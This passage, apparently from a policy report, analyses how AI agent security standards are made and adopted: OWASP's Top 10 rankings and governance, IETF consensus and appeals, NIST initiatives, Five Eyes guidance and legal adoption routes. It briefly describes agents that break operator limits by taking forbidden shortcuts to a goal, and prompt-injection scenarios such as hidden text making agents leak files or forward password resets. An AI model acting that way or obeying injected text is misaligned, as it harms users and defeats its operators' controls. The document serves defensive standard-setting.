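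OWASP kept prompt injection first because of what it calls a "defense effect". In the passage that Coker quotes from the list, OWASP argues that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database, and that the count therefore understates the risk. This may well be true, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with a low count, because the low count could always be attributed to good defences. To tell whether a risk is well defended or overrated, OWASP would need further evidence, such as the number of attempted attacks or a comparison of companies with strong and weak defences.

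There are other reasons to rank prompt injection highly. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo pointed out to ReversingLabs that, because models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, every defence reduces the chance of a successful attack but cannot eliminate it. Some injections may also be recorded under another category. If hidden text makes an agent send out a customer's file, the report may describe only the leak, and a classifier could then file it under sensitive information disclosure.

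OWASP appears not to have used a weighted average of the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, which would give it a score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. If sensitive information disclosure was second on both measures, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, in which case a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low incident score. The formula can therefore determine which risk comes first, however many people vote.

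Incident records are not a neutral check on opinion either. Vulnerability databases mostly cover flaws in widely used products, and they miss an unreported failure of a bank's in-house agent. Databases of AI harms depend heavily on news coverage, which favours failures that outsiders can easily see, such as a chatbot's false statement, over less visible ones, such as a quiet theft of data. That difference alone could explain part of the gap between misinformation and prompt injection.

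What the compilers accept as an incident also matters. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset separate from OWASP's, includes real attacks, newly disclosed software flaws, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of hired testers. Its maintainers search vulnerability databases with 56 keywords. They also create one entry for each type of test in a popular scanning tool, so the dataset can grow when the tool's developers write a new test, even if nobody has been attacked. Some entries come from OWASP's incident roundups, and the maintainers label entries with OWASP's categories, so using a dataset like this to check an OWASP ranking would partly mean comparing OWASP's judgement with itself.

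Even so, the comparison made the 2026 list more informative. Readers can see where experts and records disagree and decide which to give more weight. OWASP published the agentic Top 10 eight months before it introduced this method. In their announcement of that list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues named a real case for each of six entries, which shows that those six risks can occur but not which are more common.

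### How few people do most of the work

A standards body can have many participants while a small group does most of the work, and this is common in bodies that anyone can join. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of the IETF by Prashant Khare and seven co-authors, *The web we weave* (2022), which found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Because this group was defined by influence rather than output, the most prolific 10% probably wrote an even larger share.

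Email discussions at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages and data, were similarly uneven. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analysed 20,697 messages that about 2,900 people sent to the consortium's mailing lists between April 2002 and April 2006. People sent about seven messages each on average, but one person sent 1,077, or 5% of the total. The 111 people who wrote from Yahoo addresses, many of them probably as private individuals, sent 288 messages in total. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle were the most active companies, and IBM had twice as many authors as Microsoft.

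A small core group is more likely than a hundred occasional commenters to keep a technical document's terms consistent and notice when a change on page 4 contradicts page 40. But the relevant group for the jury theorem is then smaller than the advertised group of contributors. If nine people at OWASP decided which of several thousand comments to accept, the document's quality depended heavily on those nine. The other contributors improved it only as far as the nine understood and used their comments.

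### The effect of a well-known name

If a few people do most of the work, readers may reasonably care more about who they are than how many others helped. The effect of a contributor's reputation is usually hard to measure because well-known engineers may also write better proposals. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) separates the effect of reputation from that of proposal quality at the IETF.

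In the early 2000s the IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts each week, averaging 23 pages. Staff announced each one in an email with its title, authors and abstract. In the rush before IETF meetings, clerks often replaced some authors' names with "et al." to save time. Their choice depended on how busy they were, not on who the authors were, so it was almost like an experiment that hides names at random.

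Simcoe and Waguespack treated an author as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to that of a journal editor. They could not just compare chairs' drafts with and without the name, because drafts submitted in a rush might be less polished. To isolate the effect of a chair's name, they calculated how much publication rates fell when "et al." hid it, then subtracted the fall when "et al." hid only other authors' names.

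An earlier version of the paper, *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009), describes the sample of 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative from 2000 to 2003. The IETF published about 7% of these. The announcements for 127 of the drafts left out a chair's name. The earlier version attributes up to two-thirds of high-status authors' publication advantage to the visibility of their names. The final version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the figure at up to three-quarters.

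The effect is surprisingly large, given that every draft still listed all its authors on the front page and the email was only the start of a long public review. A chair's name in the email probably drew attention to the draft. Drafts with a visible chair's name attracted more discussion on the mailing lists and went through more revisions, both of which help a proposal reach publication. Names made no difference for another 1,326 drafts. Working groups had commissioned most of these, and people were going to read them anyway.

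Relying on names may have been a sensible way to save time. Chairs' publications received more citations from other IETF documents than other authors' publications did, and about as many from patents and academic articles. If reviewers had been publishing weak drafts by chairs out of deference, chairs' publications should have been cited less than others. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that an author's name was informative about quality. They acknowledge that their measure of status is crude and that the main result rests on those 127 drafts. A name may also signal political influence, or just that other people are likely to read the draft, so the estimate is an upper limit on the effect of status itself.

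The study looked at how engineers decide what to read, not how companies choose a standard. But if specialists who could judge a proposal themselves relied on the author's name when short of time, a company with no specialists has even more reason to. Names would then matter most for a new document competing with many others, as OWASP's agentic list was in December 2025.

### Reviewers and their employers

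OWASP stated in its press release that an expert review board had evaluated the agentic list, with "representatives from recognized bodies" including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Sotiropoulos's presentation lists the board's eleven members. Apostol Vassilev leads work on adversarial AI at NIST, and two members are researchers at the Turing Institute. Seven work for companies, two at Microsoft and one each at AWS, Cisco, Oracle, Zenity and Aquia. The presentation links the eleventh, Alejandro Saucedo, to the Linux Foundation and describes him as an adviser to the UN, the EU and the computing society ACM.

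Nobody on this list appears as an employee of the European Commission. Saucedo's role advising the EU is the closest connection, but an adviser doesn't represent the Commission. The connection to NIST is stronger, since Vassilev reviewed the list and publicly called it "technically sound, and immediately actionable".

A review like Vassilev's shows that a qualified person read the document and was willing to be associated with it. But most institutions have their own procedures for taking a position, and an employee's opinion doesn't replace them. NIST normally publishes its major guidance as a draft for public comment before issuing the final version. The agentic list did not go through that process, and Vassilev's approval doesn't oblige NIST to cite the list, change its own documents to match it or defend it if an entry proves mistaken. The word "representatives" obscures this difference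 because it usually describes people who speak for their employer.

Consultation commits an institution to even less, since an organisation can take part and still object to much of the draft. The presentation names NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, JPMorgan and Airbus among the organisations OWASP engaged with in a large public consultation. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also quote warm praise from a national cybersecurity agency without naming it, so no agency is answerable for the statement.

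The IETF avoids some of this confusion by treating all participants as individuals, even when companies pay them to take part full-time. A Google engineer who supports a proposal there formally does so in a personal capacity. The rule prevents participants from claiming their company's authority, but it can also make the company's influence harder to see.

An individual reviewer can still influence their employer. Someone who has spent weeks on a list will probably think of it when the employer needs one, and can explain it to colleagues. A reviewer's involvement could plausibly lead to official adoption, but adoption is evidence of the list's authority only once it happens.

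### Who answered the US government

Organisations commit themselves more clearly when they file a public comment in their own name. In January 2026 CAISI, NIST's unit for advanced AI, published a request for information on the security of AI agents, covering threats, ways to reduce and measure them, and how the government could help. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup by the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that more than 80 substantive comments arrived in March.

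The roundup names 43 of the respondents, and most of them come from industry:

| Type of respondent | Number named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, CrowdStrike, Okta, Hitachi |
| Industry associations | 9 | BSA, USTelecom, Frontier Model Forum |
| Universities, think tanks and other groups | 8 | Princeton, CSET at Georgetown, Partnership on AI |

The Institute chose comments it found noteworthy, so these proportions may not hold for all 80. None of the 43 is a consumer organisation, although consumers own much of the data agents handle. Large companies have staff whose job includes answering such requests, which may explain some of the imbalance.

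NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5), found that respondents widely thought agents posed new security threats and that these threats were a barrier to adoption. Respondents also broadly agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

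According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and CSET asked for this. Several respondents, including CrowdStrike and Perplexity, wanted at least one fixed barrier outside the model because they did not trust a model to refuse harmful instructions reliably. CSET and another think tank cited attacks that got past defences within the model more than 90% of the time.

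Views differed more on the details. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have their own digital identities, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domains. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for running agents in separate virtual machines because lighter forms of isolation share a core part of the operating system. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST not to assume everyone has the resources of a giant cloud provider. Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to work correctly 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

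Eighty signed comments are in some ways more useful than a claim of several hundred contributors. Readers can see what each organisation asked for, consider why it might want that, and later compare its conduct with its advice. Agreement among the organisations still needs the same caution as a vote. A company that already follows NIST's SP 800-53 saves money if the rules for agents build on it, so when many such companies recommend extending existing frameworks, they may all be doing so for that reason.

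## Open process and consensus

Organisations answered the US government's questions about agent security, but NIST's staff decide what goes into its guidance. Other bodies give participants more power, and people call both arrangements "open". The word covers at least five rights: to join the work, to read the drafts, to object and get an answer, to share in the decision, and to appeal against it or remove the people who made it. A body can grant some of these and withhold others, as the MCP project does.

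### Official criteria for an open process

In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for bodies that write international standards:

- **Transparency:** the body announces new work early, makes drafts available and allows time for written comments.
- **Openness:** relevant bodies from at least all WTO member countries can join and take part at every stage.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
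- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to real needs and, where possible, specify results instead of designs.
- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- **Development dimension:** bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

The principles have legal consequences because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The WTO has no list of bodies whose standards qualify. Weiss (2016) concludes that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, regardless of the body's name. By that test, CEN-CENELEC's standards for the EU AI Act would not qualify on their own, since only European national bodies are members. Agent standards as a group also do poorly on coherence, since at least ten documents cover agent identity alone.

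The United States has a separate test for domestic use. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to prefer standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" over standards the government writes for itself. The current version (OMB, 2016) lists five attributes of such a body. Openness means that interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part without discrimination. Balance means that a broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates. Due process includes published procedures, notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, and a fair way to resolve conflicting views. An impartial appeals process must handle procedural complaints. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

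OMB's 2014 draft was stricter than the final version. It required opportunities to participate "at all stages", as the WTO does, and "full access" to other participants' views and objections. After commenters complained about the burden, OMB removed "at all stages" and softened "full access".

Balance is the hardest of the five to check, because someone has to decide which interests count as separate. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2021) describes a rule that no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other committee. A twelve-member committee on agent security might have four members from platform companies, which build AI models and agents, four from vendors of security products, two from companies that use agents, one from a university and one from a consumer group. If the organisers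 treat platform companies and vendors as separate categories, each has exactly a third of the seats and the committee meets the stricter limit. If they group both as suppliers, that category has two-thirds of the seats and the committee fails both limits.

Neither the WTO's principles nor OMB's attributes include a way to choose or remove a body's leaders. A body could therefore satisfy both while the same few people ran it indefinitely.

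### How the IETF approves a standard

The IETF goes further than either test in several respects. Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, known as RFC 2026, set out the procedure it has used for thirty years. Salz and Bradner (2026) have drafted a replacement with the same title. A proposal for a new way for agents to prove their identity would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Draft.** An engineer posts the proposal in a public directory as an Internet-Draft. It has no official status, and the IETF removes it if nobody revises it or recommends it for publication within six months.
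2. **Working group.** A group with a charter for that topic discusses and revises the draft in open meetings and on a public mailing list.
3. **Humming.** At a meeting, the chair may ask people to hum for or against an option, to get a sense of the room.
4. **The chair's judgement.** The chair decides whether the group has dealt with the objections and, if so, declares rough consensus.
5. **Last call.** The working group gets a final chance to object, and a public comment period follows.
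6. **Approval.** The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the IETF's chair and the directors of its technical areas, decides whether to approve the document for publication.
7. **Appeal.** Someone who disagrees with a working group's decision goes first to its chairs, then to the responsible area director, then to the whole steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the senior technical body.

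Anyone appealing to the IAB must identify the decision, the grounds for challenging it and the remedy they want, within two months of the decision becoming public (IAB, 2026). According to BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the Rights of an Objector*, an objector has a right to have a material issue considered, but no right to agreement or endless reconsideration.

A published specification can become a full Internet Standard only after several independent parties have built it and shown that their versions work together. This requirement catches cases where two programmers read the same sentence differently, which discussion can miss.

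### Consensus as answered objections

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) gives the most detailed explanation of rough consensus. Resnick argues that chairs should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with option A will hear from everyone who prefers something else. Asking whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, separates preferences from real faults.

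Rough consensus requires a group to consider objections and give a reason for its decision, even when few people object. Suppose a hundred engineers support a rule that lets agents renew their own credentials, and three point out that a thief who takes over an agent could then keep access forever. If nobody responds, there is no consensus. The group might respond by limiting renewals or showing that owners can already cancel a stolen credential. The chair can then declare rough consensus, even if the three are still unhappy.

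Resnick also describes the reverse case, where a proposal can pass with five people for it and a hundred against. In his example, a small group of experts has already considered an engineer's favourite algorithm and explained why a proven one is safer. The engineer then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to post messages of support. When the chair asks what new information they have, none answers. The chair may disregard the messages because they add no argument. Resnick calls this the hardest decision a chair could face, and expects an appeals body would struggle with it too.

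Voting is also impractical because the IETF has no members and nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Humming gives the chair a rough idea of where to begin the discussion without producing a number that looks like a result.

This approach avoids some of the weaknesses of voting in large groups, because one person with independent information can stop a bad draft by raising a valid objection. Resnick also rejects two kinds of compromise that a vote would hide. In one, tired objectors give up although nobody has answered their objections. In the other, two sides agree to stop criticising each other's proposals, and the faults in both end up in the standard.

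The IETF has not always described consensus this way. Under its 1994 rules, the "dominant view" was generally supposed to prevail, and a 1998 revision added that 51% agreement was too little for rough consensus and that 99% was better than rough. An early reviewer objected in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that Resnick was proposing "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice, not clarifying it. The published version of Resnick's document is informational and changes no rules, and Resnick concedes that much of what working groups do is inconsistent with it. An outsider who trusts an IETF standard on the assumption that the working group answered every objection may therefore be mistaken.

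The method also depends heavily on the chair, who decides which objections are serious, which answers are adequate and which participants know enough for their views to count. Running a vote takes much less judgement.

Voting, which OWASP uses for its risk lists, may still be reasonable for a ranking. When an engineer shows that a login protocol exposes passwords, a revision can fix the problem, but there is no such fix for a disagreement over whether tool misuse should rank above goal hijack.

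### Choosing and removing leaders

Because chairs and directors have so much discretion, it matters who appoints the people at the top. Each year the IETF draws ten people at random from eligible volunteers to form a nominating committee, which fills places on the steering group, the IAB and the board of the company that administers the IETF. One way to qualify for the draw is to attend three of the last five IETF meetings, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most leaders serve fixed two-year terms.

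Participants can also remove an IETF leader early. If 20 people who meet the same eligibility criteria sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee the way it forms its nominating committee, and the recall committee can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority. By contrast, the Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier companies appoint their own representatives to its board.

A lottery makes it hard for current leaders to choose their successors, but the committee it produces still resembles the pool of volunteers. If 5% of that pool worked for non-profit organisations, a committee of ten would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of them. Regular attendance also takes time that a company can pay for more easily than a volunteer can.

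Appeals are easier to use than recall as a check, and some participants think they are too easy. *Requiring Support for Appealing to the IESG and IAB* (Eggert, 2026) cites complaints that people have used appeals to stall work and that handling an appeal takes far more effort than filing one. It proposes requiring three experienced supporters for an appeal to the full steering group or the IAB. The supporters would have to agree only that the matter deserves a hearing. Someone else had made a similar proposal nineteen years earlier.

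An experienced appellant could count as one of the three supporters and would normally need two more, while a newcomer would need all three and might not know anyone to ask. A security researcher who joined to report a single flaw would therefore find it harder to appeal than an engineer who attends every meeting. Yet Resnick's account of consensus is meant to protect such isolated objectors. The proposal still lets the steering group and the IAB hear an appeal without enough supporters, and it leaves the first two stages open to everyone.

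### OWASP, NIST and CEN-CENELEC

OWASP's GenAI Security Project is about as open as a standards body can be in who may take part and who may read its work. Its charter invites researchers, companies, policymakers and others to participate, and promises free access to everything the project produces. According to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, contributors do not have to join OWASP.

OWASP's rules on decisions are more restrictive. Under its *Project Governance*, most decisions use "lazy consensus", which means a proposal can go ahead if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. Disagreements that discussion does not settle go to the initiative's leader, then to the core management team, and finally to the board of directors. Everyone may express an opinion in a vote, but only the votes of initiative leaders, core team members and directors are binding.

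| Criterion | IETF | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone may join a working group | Anyone may contribute or make a proposal |
| Balance | No seats for interest groups; participants act as individuals | No rule on the balance of interests |
| Due process | Public drafts, open discussion and last call | At least 72 hours to object; major decisions made public |
| Appeals | Four stages, covering technical errors as well as procedure | Escalation up to the board; no independent appeal |
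| Consensus | The chair judges whether the group has answered objections | Silence counts as consent; if needed, leaders vote |
| Removal of leaders (not in A-119) | Petition, then a randomly drawn committee | Two-thirds vote of the board; the core team can also remove initiative leaders |

The clearest difference is in how leaders keep or lose their positions. At OWASP, the current directors and core team elect new directors. The board appoints some core team members, and the others lead initiatives that the core team and board have approved. Directors can remove one another, but ordinary contributors cannot remove them. The board can also rewrite the governance rules on its own.

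OWASP's rules set no limit on how many leaders may come from one company or industry. They would therefore not prevent one company from dominating the project, though this doesn't show that any does. Contributors who lose an argument can leave and publish their own version, because OWASP's licence lets anyone revise and republish its documents. That version would lack OWASP's endorsement, which is the reason many readers defer to the list.

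NIST's agent guidance doesn't fit OMB's scheme well. The circular distinguishes consensus standards from "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use. NIST's guidance is also meant for private companies, but NIST's staff write it, sometimes with outside co-authors, and nobody outside the agency has a vote. When NIST opens a draft for comment, as it did with its taxonomy of attacks in November, outsiders can only read it and object. This process is less open than the IETF's, though a small company may find it easier to use, since writing one comment takes less time than following a working group for a year.

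National standards bodies hold the right to participate in CEN-CENELEC. A developer in Lyon or a charity in Warsaw has to work through one to influence the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. This lets every member country take part, but it adds a step for the people the standard will affect. Each national body can also set its own priorities before an objection reaches the European committee.

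### From openness to authority

Supporters of open processes generally reason as follows:

1. Everyone affected by the standard can take part.
2. Those who take part will notice and raise the serious problems.
3. The group has to answer each problem or change the draft.
4. The final standard therefore has few serious faults, and outsiders can follow it without checking it themselves.

The first step is flawed because people who are allowed to participate may not be able to. OMB itself tells agencies to consider whether fees and methods of participation keep out small companies, public interest groups or the general public. The IETF has few formal barriers, but companies can pay employees to participate full-time, and a small share of contributors write a large share of its drafts. Bucknall and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Corinne Cath of "cultural barriers to openness" at the IETF,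 including confrontational working practices that shut out non-profit organisations. Blunt criticism may help a group find faults in a draft, which supports the third step, but it may also drive away people who would have found other faults. This harm is hard to measure because there is no record of what people who never joined would have said.

Many people affected by agent standards would not attend a standards meeting even if it welcomed them. Someone whose medical records leak through a clinic's scheduling agent, for example, probably doesn't know that a protocol was involved.

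Participants can also miss a danger because they all work in similar conditions. The early internet's technical notes were called "requests for comments" to signal that anyone could say anything, but most users were academics who trusted one another, and few had reason to think like attackers. Bucknall and colleagues quote a contemporary view that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy. The basic TCP/IP protocols could not check whether a message came from its stated address. In November 1988 a graduate student's self-replicating program disabled more than 6,000 computers, and soon afterwards the researcher Steve Bellovin published a list of serious security flaws in the protocols.

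The third step depends on how a body treats silence. Under lazy consensus, a flawed proposal passes if nobody notices the flaw in time. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of reading a proposal closely and spotting a particular flaw within 72 hours. With 50 readers acting independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten readers, it falls to 18%. This hardly matters for a change of wording, but 72 hours of silence is weak evidence that a recommendation on how agents should store passwords is safe. OWASP requires an explicit vote on strategic and legal matters, but its governance rules don't include a similar exception for technical advice with serious consequences.

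If the first three steps hold, the fourth is plausible, although a group can still answer an objection badly. But the argument would then show only that people have good reason to defer to open standards, not that they do. Openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for wide use, since MCP spread early on under a single company and DNSSEC, an open standard, has had low uptake.

An open process may have a stronger effect on people who lose an argument. If a group rejects an engineer's proposal after a fair hearing and explains why, the engineer can implement the agreed version without feeling cheated. This is deference in the strict sense, since the engineer still thinks the decision was wrong. Such deference is most likely among people who took part or know how the process works. A company that picks a standard from a search result has no such experience, so the IETF's reputation probably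 matters more to it than the IETF's procedure.

### Whether agents change too fast for consensus

The main practical objection to this kind of process is that it takes too long. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that two of the IETF's aims conflict, because testing a design and hearing all interested parties takes time, while fast-moving technology needs standards soon. The pressure is greater for agents. New versions of the MCP specification came out in March 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, so an IETF group that spent two years on a security extension could end up designing it for a version few people still used. Bucknall and colleagues warn governments that formal standards processes risk losing out to faster efforts led by industry.

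Bodies with lighter procedures can publish often. OWASP released three guides in the two weeks to 10 November 2026, on data security, agentic applications and generating exploits with language models. But separate teams can work in parallel, so readers cannot tell from the dates how long each guide took or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI suggests that a consensus body can move quickly. OSI's committees aimed to complete their specifications before anyone had built working products, and by the early 1990s many of them were coordinating that work by email over TCP/IP, the system they hoped to replace. The IETF, which was responsible for TCP/IP by then, also worked by consensus and let anyone object, but it moved faster, partly because it expected proposals to come with working software.

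Releasing a standard quickly can also make its problems slower to fix later. One proposed remedy for the launch-command problem that OX Security found in MCP's software kits was to launch only verified servers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have stopped every existing server that starts from such a command until its author published a conforming description. If someone had raised the problem before the first release, fixing it might have taken a few weeks of argument, but by April 2026 it would have required thousands of developers to act.

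A group should therefore spend more time on objections when a mistake would be harder to reverse. OWASP can correct a poor ranking in the next edition, and readers lose little in the meantime. Rules about how agents prove their identity or obtain permission end up in other people's software, so they deserve a slower process even when the technology is changing quickly. Developers can try a draft while the discussion continues, as they did with HTTP, though a draft that becomes popular is soon almost as hard to change as a finished standard.

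OMB's circular lets a federal agency use a standard from another source if no suitable consensus standard exists, and wide use in the market counts in that standard's favour. A protocol such as MCP could therefore enter government use because it spread quickly, without meeting the five criteria.

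## Adoption by governments and in law

A government that uses MCP because its suppliers already do is acting like any other customer, but governments can also change what happens to people who ignore a standard. Six kinds of official action do this, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Official act | Result of ignoring the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in guidance | No direct penalty | Five Eyes guidance on agents lists OWASP's agentic Top 10 |
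| Procurement terms | No contract, or a breach of one | US defence contracts require NIST SP 800-171 |
| Supervisors' expectations | Harder questions from an examiner | US bank supervisors point to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
| Safe harbour | Loss of a defence in court | Ohio's data breach law names NIST and ISO standards |
| Presumption of conformity | The need to prove compliance another way | EU security rules for connected devices |
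| Incorporation by reference | A breach of the law itself | Nevada requires shops to follow the payment card standard |

The order is only approximate. A company that sells only to the Pentagon, for example, cares far more about a contract term than about a legal defence in an Ohio court. Nearly everything governments have published about agents belongs in the first row.

### Government guidance on agents

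The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It groups the risks under privilege, design, behaviour, structure and accountability. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step. The agencies recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

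The guidance cites several private lists. Its further reading includes OWASP's agentic Top 10, OWASP's list for language-model applications, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An appendix suggests using OWASP's web list to work out likely threats. But the agencies warn that existing frameworks, including OWASP's language-model list and ATLAS, may miss attacks unique to agents. That passage doesn't mention the agentic list, which by then had been out for almost five months. OWASP can truthfully say that six national agencies cite its agentic list, though they cite it only as further reading.

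CISA (2026) told organisations to "read and implement" the guidance, whereas in July ASD (2026), the Australian centre's parent agency, only urged them to review it. The document disclaims liability for any loss that results from relying on it, but such advice can still acquire some legal weight. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, told them to expect growing compliance demands and to build "defensible records" of how they reduce risk. If a badly secured agent later leaks customers' data, a court may ask what a reasonable company would have done, and the claimant's lawyer can point to the guidance.

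The US government's main programme is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's unit for advanced AI launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

1. **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work. It also promotes US leadership in international bodies.
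2. **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that stop agents from working together. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
3. **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security tests that protocol designers and buyers can use.

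Under this plan, NIST supplies evidence and companies write most of the standards. The initiative began by gathering opinions through the request for information on agent security and a paper on agent identity, with listening sessions planned from April.

The identity work was still at an early stage in November. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still describes it as a potential project on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre has published a summary of the comments it received and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

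Two NIST staff members argue in *Back to the Future* that most identity problems with agents are old ones, such as shared passwords and access keys that never expire, and that OAuth and other industry standards already provide a starting point. They also warn against asking people to approve too many actions, because users get into the habit of clicking "allow". Companies can follow both this warning and the Five Eyes advice on human approval if they reserve approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse.

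NIST's control overlays for agents could eventually carry more force than its other work. FIPS 200, a binding standard, already requires federal agencies to select their security controls from SP 800-53, so a finished overlay could affect government systems well before private ones. But the agent overlays are still proposals, more than a year after NIST published the concept paper in August 2025.

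Unlike most agent standards, the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone having told it to. The agencies explicitly treat an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed", so prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, they classify it as an attack if hidden text makes an inbox agent forward password resets, but as a control incident if the agent forwards them because it has found a forbidden shortcut to its goal.

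The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, including notifying the government. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models.

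| Work on agents | Status in late 2026 | Standards it cites or builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Published, voluntary | Three OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI framework, ETSI's AI security standard |
| NIST's agent identity work | Possible project, open for comment | OAuth and other industry identity standards |
| NIST's agent overlays | Planned | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Ten practices for control incidents | Published, voluntary | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guide |

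### Purchasing and supervision

Government procurement can make a voluntary document compulsory for a whole industry without new legislation. NIST's SP 800-171 sets requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST has no power to impose them on companies, but a standard clause in US defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, makes contractors' systems subject to those requirements.

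False claims of compliance can be expensive. Contractors score themselves against SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, and an outside consultant later put it at −142. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who deceive the government to obtain money. A similar clause could require suppliers of AI agents to follow an agent standard, though an agency would first need a standard precise enough to score suppliers against.

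Supervisors have a less formal kind of influence. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates US bank supervisors, retired its own cybersecurity assessment tool in August 2025 and pointed banks to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and several alternatives. A bank that uses the framework can answer an examiner's questions in familiar terms, without first having to explain a method of its own. Under a rule the banking agencies adopted in 2021, supervisory guidance "does not have the force and effect of law", and examiners may not penalise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act against unsafe practices, and banks have good reason to use methods their examiners recognise.

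### Payment card rules

Private contracts can work much like procurement rules, as OWASP's list of web security flaws shows. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The card companies require banks to enforce the standard, and the banks write it into their contracts with shops. A shop that doesn't comply can lose the ability to take card payments.

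Version 1.2 of PCI DSS, published in 2008, required merchants to protect their web applications against ten kinds of flaw, the same ten as on OWASP's 2007 list. It added that if OWASP updated its guide, "the current version must be used". OWASP's volunteers could therefore change the contractual duties of merchants around the world by publishing a new edition. From 2010, PCI DSS named OWASP as one of several examples of good practice, and version 4.0, published in 2022, lists classes of attack in its own words.

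The sums can be large. After intruders stole card data from the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected more than $13 million from the company's two banks, which recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco sued Visa, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties.

OWASP describes its web Top 10 as primarily an awareness document, so the card companies used the list for a purpose its writers had not designed it for. The same could happen to the agentic Top 10 if payment companies, insurers or large buyers begin requiring it. "Agent goal hijack" is a useful heading for a design discussion, but nobody can yet reliably prevent it, so a shop could not reliably meet a contract that required it to do so.

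### Safe harbours and state AI laws

A safe harbour rewards people for following a standard without punishing those who don't. Under Ohio's 2018 data protection law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". The law names the frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Connecticut's safe harbour protects companies only from punitive damages.

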